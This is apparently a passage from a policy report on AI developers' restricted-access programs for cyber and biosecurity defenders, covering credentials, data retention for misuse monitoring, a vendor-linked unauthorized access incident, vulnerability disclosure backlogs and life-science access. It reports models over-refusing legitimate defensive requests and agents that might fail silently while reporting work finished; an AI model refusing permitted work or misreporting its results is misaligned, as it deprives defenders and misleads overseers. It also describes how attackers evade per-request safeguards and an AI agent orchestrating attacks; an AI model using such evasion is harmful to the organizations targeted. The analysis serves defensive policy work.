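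A ban in the program's terms needs a safeguard to enforce it. After joining Anthropic's program in April, Helton reported in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 did not reliably refuse work in a category the program still prohibited.

### Seats, credentials and client work

Limits on seats reduce the number of people who could misuse the model or lose control of their login. Anthropic counts every administrator of an organization toward its limits, even those who do no testing. A company with 15 administrators would have 60 of its 75 Red Team seats left for testers, and only 10 of its 25 Specialized seats.

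Rules on credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, for example by making keys expire after seven days. The Red Team and Specialized tiers go further and require organizations to turn API keys off. Anthropic recommends that software prove its identity through the organization's existing login system instead. This takes some work to set up and breaks older tools that rely on a stored key.

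Individual members of OpenAI's program lose access if they switch off the required account security. To get it back, they must restore the settings and verify their identity again. Someone who has lost every way of signing in can use a saved recovery code, but must then wait 48 hours. This delay gives the real owner time to notice an attempted theft, but it could also lock a defender out for the most important two days of an attack.

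Members must also keep their own security work separate from work for clients, whom the developer has not checked. In Anthropic's developer console, a firm can put the two kinds of work in separate workspaces and apply the looser safeguards to only one. On a Team plan, access covers the whole organization, so a small firm must not serve customers from that account until Anthropic approves the service, and it can lose its access if it does. Independent bug bounty research counts as internal use, even though the software belongs to someone else, so researchers don't need to apply separately.

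### Why monitoring needs records

Safeguards that examine one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A defender could ask any of these questions, but together they may point to an attack.

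Automated attacks make this problem worse. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic documented an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Attackers can also send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. To recognize either pattern, the developer has to store requests long enough to compare them.

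Under a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, Anthropic keeps everything users send to its Mythos-class models, and everything the models produce, for 30 days (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). The rule also covers the public Fable models, because they share the same underlying model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode earlier agreements that promised some businesses zero retention.

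By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Even with these protections, security teams have good reasons to object. Their conversations may contain unpatched flaws, maps of internal networks, passwords recovered after a breach and data from clients who never agreed to share it. If the developer keeps a copy, thieves have another place to steal this information from. Companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that they also face strict rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Adding a supplier that stores sensitive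 data can require them to notify every customer and change their contracts. For these reasons, a retention rule effectively denies some defenders access.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. It maintained that retention was essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. The following week, OpenAI said it was testing a way to monitor customers without access to their conversations.

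Even with complete records, the developer cannot tell whether an attack is authorized, because it usually does not see the letter giving the tester permission. Changes in behavior are more informative, such as a defensive team suddenly writing exploits at night. An attacker can also spread the work over more than 30 days, so that the stored records never cover all of it at once.

### Storage under the customer's control

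On September 1, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

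Pogorelec reported that by late November this was available as a public beta on most platforms that offer Claude. Each warning arrives as a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor responses, so a company can feed it into its existing security software without copying the conversation.

| | Anthropic's standard retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
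|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records stay | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who gets the warning | Anthropic | The customer | OpenAI, as a narrow safety signal |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

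Sending warnings to the customer works well when someone has stolen an honest customer's login, because the customer wants to stop the theft and knows which activity is normal. But if the customer is a front company, the warning goes to the attacker. OpenAI's design at least alerts the developer, but without seeing the conversation, OpenAI may struggle to tell an attack from a false alarm. It would make sense to let well-known organizations review their own warnings and to require outside review for firms that are harder to check.

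The compromise also requires customers to pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data, although Anthropic adds no charge of its own. Customers also need staff who can investigate the warnings, and a small testing firm, unlike a bank, may not have them.

Anthropic has also made exceptions to its retention rule, allowing eligible customers to use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. Organizations with such an exemption can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for internal work. Some users with loosened safeguards therefore leave no records that would reveal a pattern across requests, although Anthropic still screens each request. These are probably among the customers Anthropic knows best, but their credentials can still be stolen.

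### Withdrawing access

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In its September approval email, it also limited each approval to the uses described in the application, so a member whose work changes can break the rules even if the new work involves no attacks.

Withdrawing access stops further use, but an attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written, so withdrawal prevents more harm when monitoring detects misuse quickly. The main risk for defenders is losing a tool they rely on, perhaps during an incident and because of a false alarm. Moving a user to a lower access tier during an investigation would be less disruptive than removing access entirely, and would still take away the most dangerous help.

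### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

The first public failure of these controls began on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since that day. A person familiar with the matter supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), the group also used other unreleased Anthropic models.

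The unauthorized use lasted at least two weeks. On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access. Later that month, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off. The users reportedly did no cybersecurity work with the model and described themselves as curious. This offers developers little reassurance, because a criminal group with the same access could have behaved differently.

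Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." It said it had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* added that an employee of an Anthropic contractor appeared to be involved.

A contractor can be a weak point because it may be able to reach a restricted model without being admitted to the program. Anthropic's later rules on named users, company devices and short-lived credentials apply to the program's members. A developer also needs equally strict rules for its suppliers and an up-to-date list of every outside system that can reach the model. Glasswing's size added to the risk. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of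 people at the participating companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen."

In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams criticized Anthropic for not detecting the group, arguing that a company with a model as dangerous as Anthropic described should have excellent systems for spotting anomalies. The criticism seems fair, since the company was responding to an outside report two weeks after the access began. But monitoring for hacking requests might have missed these users, who reportedly made none, so Anthropic would have had to notice that they were unauthorized.

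Poor security at the developer is weak evidence about a model's abilities, which AISI and others had tested directly, but Williams and Daring Fireball also saw the incident as a reason to doubt that the model was so dangerous. The incident makes theft by a state more plausible. Nobody has presented evidence that it happened, though Lindner concluded that China must already have the model. As Tech Brew (2026) pointed out, the group had Mythos Preview before CISA did, so a developer cannot count a defender's lead from the announcement date without checking who else has access.

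### False blocks on approved work

While the group was using Mythos Preview freely, many legitimate researchers were complaining that weaker models had started refusing their requests. In early April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun blocking exploit development that it had allowed days earlier. Helton ran into the same safeguards while asking about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking code changes.

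Approval reduces these blocks but does not end them. Anthropic warns members that they may still encounter refusals for permitted work while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI says the model itself may decline to help, or a surrounding safety system may stop the request, slow it down or send it to another model. The safety system may therefore still block a defender who has a model trained to refuse less.

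The best measurements of wrongful refusals come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall, ranging from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates include answers that were too vague to act on.

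| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Requests in which students said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those without such a claim. Some of this second difference could have come from the tasks themselves, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission from the refused requests and resubmitted them. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Requests with both a claim of permission and a suspicious word were refused 50% of the time, but this figure rests on few cases, because the overall rates imply that only about 5%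 of all requests contained such words.

There was some reason for these models not to rely on users' claims of permission, since attackers can make the same claims. An access program attaches permission to a verified account, so users do not have to argue for it in each request. The 2024 rates are therefore weak evidence of how often approved members get blocked today. OpenAI's test of advanced requests is closer to members' situation, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did very well on it. However, OpenAI chose the requests, and the result does not show how often members' ordinary work gets blocked.

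False blocks will matter more as defenders hand work to AI agents. A person can rephrase a refused request or do the task by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent responding to a break-in might fail silently and report the job as finished. Developers could reduce this risk by sending the defender's software a code for every block that distinguishes a refusal from a technical failure.

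### Supplying a service instead of the model

A developer can avoid the need for many of these controls by giving defenders the results of a model's work instead of access to the model, as Anthropic does with its code scanner. *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes three ways to get such help: using the scanner directly, using a security product that contains it, or hiring a consulting firm such as Accenture or Deloitte. Scheme D, the adversarial testing service, would go further by simulating attacks.

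| What the defender gets | What someone who steals the defender's account could get | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The model with looser safeguards | Help with attacks on anyone, within the tier's limits | Some privacy and convenience |
| An automated code scan | A list of flaws in the defender's code | The freedom to explore other questions |
| A simulated attack by the model's operator | A report on weaknesses in the defender's systems | Control over who enters those systems |

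A service greatly reduces what an attacker gains from a stolen customer account, because the thief cannot aim the model at new victims. A stolen report could still endanger the customer, since it may describe unfixed vulnerabilities. A service also reduces the number of people who can use the model directly from thousands to the operator's staff. Those employees and their contractors then need the strictest controls, since the April incident involved someone working for a supplier.

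For a hospital with no security researchers, a scan and a suggested patch are probably more useful than the model itself. An experienced researcher loses much more without direct access to the model, because finding an unusual flaw often means following a hunch, testing it and changing direction, which a fixed scan does not allow. The operator of a simulated attack may also withhold details of its methods to keep them from spreading, which would make it harder for the client to repeat the test after repairs.

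Scheme D is also expensive, because someone has to plan each attack, protect the client's data and make sure the test does not shut down a working system. If the operator charges the full price, many hospitals and water utilities will be unable to pay. Automated scans are cheaper, so a developer could offer them widely while reserving simulated attacks for systems whose failure would harm the most people.

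## Turning access into repaired systems

Defenders still have to repair the vulnerabilities a model finds. When Anthropic published Project Glasswing's early results in May 2026, it wrote that progress in software security was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what the model found, rather than by finding vulnerabilities.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

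One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. Such libraries check the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Mythos Preview built an exploit that forges certificates, so an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. The flaw now has a patch and is publicly cataloged as CVE-2026-5194.

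A flaw like this starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces and that no one has yet checked. AI has sped up finding candidates more than any other step.

Somebody then has to confirm that the candidate is real. Anthropic sends candidates to six outside security firms, which reproduce each problem, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. AI can help with this. Anthropic's code scanner, for example, explains how to reproduce a finding, estimates its severity and drafts instructions for a patch. But people make the final judgment, and there are too few of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that its models had found more than 29,000 candidates in six months and people had reviewed only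 about 6,000.

Next, Anthropic privately reports its findings to the maintainers. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it, and the company includes a suggested patch where it can. Before sending a project a large number of reports, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain. By May, some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

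Maintainers have to make sure that a patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. Anthropic said in May that flaws of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that had already been patched. As far as Anthropic knew, 455 of the 530 such flaws it had reported by then were still unpatched.

The patch still has to reach people's devices. Because wolfSSL is a component of other products, each manufacturer has to put the new version into its own software, test it and send out an update for owners to install. Skipping the tests is risky. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024, and note that administrators have to balance installing updates against keeping their systems running. They think AI has so far made vulnerabilities much easier to find but has helped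 less with patching them.

Anthropic's public count stops at patches made "upstream", in the original project, and the company warns that these patches won't necessarily be widely installed. Outsiders can therefore tell that a fix for the wolfSSL flaw exists, but not how many of the billions of devices that use wolfSSL have received it.

### What Glasswing's partners found

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, mostly in software they build or maintain. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers.

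In October, Anthropic gave a much larger total. Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical in severity.

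The 10,000 flaws reported in May can't be compared directly with the 129,000 reported two months later, because the May total included only serious flaws and the later one includes flaws of every severity. Anthropic also expanded the program in June, so the two totals come from different groups. A more reasonable comparison is between the 10,000 in May and the 33,000 serious flaws reported later, although the later number appears to include some from Anthropic's own scans.

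The October total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as high. Partners outside the survey probably found many flaws too, but those with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer, which would make Anthropic's estimate too high. These totals count flaws that partners found, some of which may not have been fixed yet.

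Mozilla's results are more informative because they include repairs. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be due to the model alone. Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks both said the model found more flaws than their standard processes could have. The 271 fixes show that an organization can keep up with a large number of findings when it maintains the code and distributes the updates itself.

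Other organizations have also repaired their own code quickly. Anthropic says customers of its code scanner patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7. It attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a similar effort within Anthropic, though an "issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability.

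### What happened to the open-source reports

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source projects. A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quoted the May figures for flaws reported and patched, and the table compares them with the November figures.

| Count | Meaning | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Everything the models flagged, before any check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
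| Reported | Findings that Anthropic or its partner firms sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | Reported flaws with a released fix that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | Reported minus patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled because Anthropic sent reports faster than maintainers fixed the flaws. Some of the 5,087 reports are probably wrong, since 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic also says it probably misses some patches that projects release without an advisory.

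Findings also queue before they reach maintainers. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it has not reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, drew a harsher conclusion from the disclosure ledger, where Anthropic publishes the hashes of its findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries.

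| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and wrote that the result "looks like a staggering failure." That comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has seen or could be expected to patch.

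The count of 217 fixed flaws is probably also too low. Those and the 4,866 entries marked reported add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard. A patched flaw therefore seems likely to keep the label "reported" until its disclosure window closes and Anthropic publishes the details. If so, about 412 of the 4,866 already had a patch. VulnCheck itself has linked 442 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

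VulnCheck also concluded that fixes had stalled, because the ledger gained only 15 entries between September and November. But Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over about the same period, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's claims with the dashboard and also found that some of the criticism holds up and some rests on a misreading.

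The 1,654 duplicates are also disputed. Garrity took their rapid growth as evidence that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But according to Anthropic's glossary, a ledger entry marked as a duplicate matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Better evidence for Garrity's point is that he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also described an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report arrived.

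VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the findings are more convincing. Anthropic's true positive rate, 94.2% in November, is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real. It includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers see no reason to fix. Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among findings with both ratings in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. The partners' totals of serious flaws could also be inflated if the partners relied on the model's ratings.

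Some maintainers have received a much lower share of useful reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were awaiting assessment. VulnCheck connects these reports to a new Anthropic service that skips human review, so they do not refute the 94.2% figure. Curl is also unusually well audited. Still, a maintainer may have to check many reports to make a few small repairs.

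Neither the dashboard nor the ledger shows how many flaws Glasswing's partners have fixed in their own products, because both list only what Anthropic's models found in open-source projects. Cornelißen points out that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the flaw never appears in either. The partners' 129,000 flaws are also verified and come from a survey, whereas the dashboard starts with unverified candidates. In May, The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* mixed the two groups by comparing the partners' 10,000 serious flaws with 97 open-source patches. The partners' actual fix rate could be far higher than that comparison implies.

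### How a backlog grows

Faster discovery does not help much unless repair speeds up too. In a hypothetical example, defenders find 1,000 flaws a month and fix 300. The backlog grows by 700 a month, so after six months there are 4,200 known, unfixed flaws. Even if they then stopped searching, they would need another 14 months to fix the backlog.

| Change | Backlog after six months |
|---|---|
| None: 1,000 found and 300 fixed each month | 4,200 |
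| Twice as many found | 10,200 |
| Twice as many fixed | 2,400 |

The flaws existed before anyone found them, so a larger backlog does not mean the software has become less safe. But someone could steal the list of unfixed flaws, and as it grows, defenders have more commitments to meet under disclosure deadlines. An attacker may also find any of these flaws independently, just as AISLE and Anthropic each found the same OpenSSL flaw.

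The order of repairs matters as well as their number. Suppose 200 of each month's 1,000 flaws are serious, the same proportion as at Cloudflare. If maintainers repair the serious ones first, they can fix all 1,200 that turn up in six months, plus 600 others. The backlog is still 4,200 flaws, but none of them are serious. If maintainers pick flaws at random, they fix only 360 of the serious ones and leave 840 open.

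Maintainers can fix the most serious flaws first only if they can tell which ones are serious. A model that labels nine out of ten flaws as serious gives them little help in choosing. Better severity ratings could therefore make people safer even if maintainers fixed the same number of flaws.

### What a published patch gives attackers

A patch can help attackers before it has protected everyone. With open-source software, anyone can compare the old and new code, which often reveals where the flaw was. An attacker can then write an exploit and use it on machines whose owners have not yet updated. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of this work. An attacker who starts from a patch also doesn't need a model that is good at finding flaws, because the patch points to one.

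For this reason, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. The delay makes attacks harder but can't hide the change in the code. It may also be too short for companies that are slow to install patches.

The growing number of patches also makes installation harder. By May, Palo Alto Networks had put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its batches to keep growing. Administrators have to test each patch before installing it. Anthropic recommends shorter testing schedules and protections that work even when a patch is late, such as secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs.

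Anthropic will also shorten its disclosure deadlines. For vulnerabilities it reports from January 1, 2027, it aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it is not, instead of 90. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic publishes details then, but still holds back the full technical details. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days.

Shorter deadlines put pressure on slow vendors and let users protect themselves without a patch, for example by turning off the affected feature. If others can find the same flaws with similar models, keeping them secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. But a shorter deadline will not make volunteer maintainers who are already behind work faster, and more of their unpatched flaws could become public. Anthropic may grant 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress, which helps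 projects already working on a fix more than those with nobody available.

### Triage, translation and distribution

Ee and Kraprayoon argued in June that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organizations that need it most. They called for a government-backed effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The new effort would involve triage, translation and distribution.

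Triage here means choosing which defenders to help first. Ee and Kraprayoon would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and consider how long each system takes to recover as well as the harm from losing it. A well-protected power grid might be back in hours, but a damaged water plant could take days. They would also prioritize products that many sectors share. The four vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, so fixing this equipment would protect many kinds of organization.

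Translation means turning a general model into a tool that works in a particular setting. National laboratories could provide digital twins (realistic simulations of industrial control systems) so developers can test tools without endangering a working plant. Operators would then help improve the tools, and people would keep control of important decisions until the tools had proved reliable. Governments could pay for this work directly or promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.

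Distribution means getting the tools to organizations and providing people who can run them. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest placing engineers with the operators, as the software company Palantir does with its defense customers. They also mention a proposal by Kamile Lukosiute of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, for a national program to train people to help poorly funded defenders. The program would resemble AmeriCorps, the US public service scheme.

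UPGRADE, a program of the US health research agency ARPA-H, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch vulnerabilities in hospitals. Equipment makers, security experts and hospital technology staff all take part, and one team is building hospital-scale digital twins. This work addresses a problem that access to a model cannot solve, which is knowing whether a patch will interfere with patient care. But UPGRADE is a research program, and hospitals will still need money and staff to use whatever it produces.

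Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October. The mission includes the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who protect power grids, water systems and transport. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) described it as a step beyond just giving defenders access to models. It has eleven partner firms, including CrowdStrike, Hitachi and PwC, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026).

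On-site engineers are probably the most valuable part of the program for a small utility, because they can also deal with problems other than software flaws, such as the default password at the water station in Aliquippa. Constantin quotes a description of these systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix." However, engineers can visit only so many sites, so the program's value depends heavily on which operators it chooses.

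Governments can also organize distribution. In August, Texas Cyber Command started Project Watershed 250, a pilot that connects the state's water utilities with public and private security services. *Claroty Public Sector, LLC Services Available Through Project Watershed 250* (Sovada, 2026) announced in November that Claroty, which protects industrial equipment, was in the first group of providers. A state agency can reach small utilities that would never apply to an AI company, and the help they get need not involve a frontier model.

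Anthropic launched OSS Scanner for open-source software on the same day as its infrastructure program. Projects that sign up get free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and maintainers receive the results without waiting for human review. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that this moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. That may suit some projects, because a maintainer who knows the code can often dismiss a false alarm faster than an outside firm. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

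That restriction is sensible, but it leaves out the projects with the worst backlogs, which need extra people more than another scan. Akrites, a Linux Foundation effort that began in June, is closer to what they need. According to *Policy Pulse*, it gives critical open-source projects a shared team for responding to security incidents and a single process for disclosure. About 20 organizations founded it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. If the team also helps write and test patches, it could shorten their backlogs.

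OpenAI called its broader approach "controlled acceleration" in an action plan that also proposed extending Trusted Access for Cyber to allied democracies over time. Ee and Kraprayoon support this but say allies would need suitable tools and skilled people as well as a model and credits.

### Measuring success

A program to protect computer systems succeeds if attackers break into fewer of them, or do less harm when they get in. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of this because it rises when defenders spend more on searching, count minor bugs or count the same bug twice. It should also eventually fall if the software is getting safer. The number of flaws patched is a better measure, and the number of patches installed is better still, but even installed patches do not help much if attackers were never likely to use the flaws.

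So far there is little evidence about whether Glasswing has reduced attacks. In October, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." It has described one prevented crime, at a partner bank. An attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, and Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer. That case doesn't show whether Glasswing's patches prevent break-ins.

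VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 cataloged vulnerabilities it linked to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let people without an account read its database. Garrity sees the low number as a reason to doubt that these flaws were ever very dangerous. It could also mean that patches arrived in time, or that attackers have not yet turned to the more recent flaws. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how often attackers exploit flaws of similar severity and age that other people found.

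Developers could collect better evidence from their own programs. Because Anthropic admitted Glasswing's members in two waves, it could compare how often attackers broke into early and later members during the months when only the early members had the model. The early members were larger and better defended, so the comparison would have to account for each group's record of break-ins before April. It could also miss most of the benefit, which may go to the members' customers, who install the patches without being in the program.

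Two other measurements would be easier to make. A developer could work with vendors to publish the share of machines patched after 30, 90 and 180 days for a sample of serious flaws. It could also scan the same projects every few months with the same model and budget. If each scan found fewer new serious flaws, the maintainers would be removing flaws faster than they were adding them.

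## Giving biosecurity researchers greater access

In biology, defenders protect people from disease outbreaks, whether the cause is nature, a laboratory accident or an attacker. OpenAI offers groups that do this work GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model that it built for life-science research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* gives examples of the work. Fourth Eon Biosecurity builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can stop unsafe or malicious ones. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, designs and evaluates possible treatments for new biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) works to speed up vaccine development. Others build early-warning systems, model how a disease might spread or develop diagnostic tests.

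*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes biosecurity from biosafety. Biosecurity mainly means preventing people from deliberately making, obtaining or releasing harmful biological agents, while biosafety concerns accidents in legitimate research. An access program has to consider both, because an approved scientist could accidentally cause an outbreak.

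### Why software defense is a poor guide

When a researcher finds a flaw in a browser, its maker can write one patch and send it to every user. But to protect people from a new disease, someone has to design a vaccine or drug, test it in people, get it approved, manufacture it and give it to patients. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) estimates that a new drug in the United States takes 10 to 15 years from the discovery of a biological target to approval. In emergencies, CEPI hopes to produce vaccines against new epidemic threats in 100 days. A six-month lead could be long enough for a large software repair effort, but it is only 5% of a ten-year drug program.

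AI has so far sped up the early steps of drug development the most. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, and nearly 50% of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the usual 10–15%. Many drugs act by attaching to a target, so the result could save researchers a lot of time. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many delays in drug development come from policy and operations. As of April 2026, no drug designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

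Admitting the wrong user is also a harder mistake to undo in biology. A software exploit loses most of its value once users install the patch, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous for as long as people lack protection against it. Coordinated disclosure works poorly too, because there is no vendor to tell, and publishing a vulnerability in human biology after 90 days would mostly help attackers if no treatment existed.

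Permission does not separate honest work from misuse as neatly in biology as it does in software. A penetration test is legitimate if the system's owner agrees to it, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. Honest work and misuse also often look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

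Some biological defenses, however, are software. Companies that screen DNA orders and agencies that watch for outbreaks can update their systems quickly. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. They warn that conventional screening relies heavily on similarity to known hazards and may miss unfamiliar designs. A developer that expects its lead to be short should give priority to people who improve screening and detection, because their work can protect others within months if DNA suppliers and health agencies adopt it.

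Society needs scientists to do dual-use work for many years, and someone has to decide who may use a powerful model for it. For vaccines and drugs, this is a better reason to restrict access than a short head start, which is a weak one.

### What approved scientists get from Anthropic

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a classifier sent almost all biology requests to a weaker Opus model. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier to let through far more questions about health and basic biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

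Approval for security work does not remove these limits, even on the Mythos models, so life scientists must go through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. By September, Anthropic and the US government had together enrolled the first participants. They could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research and development, and all its other safeguards stayed in place. At first, only a set of US organizations could use the model.

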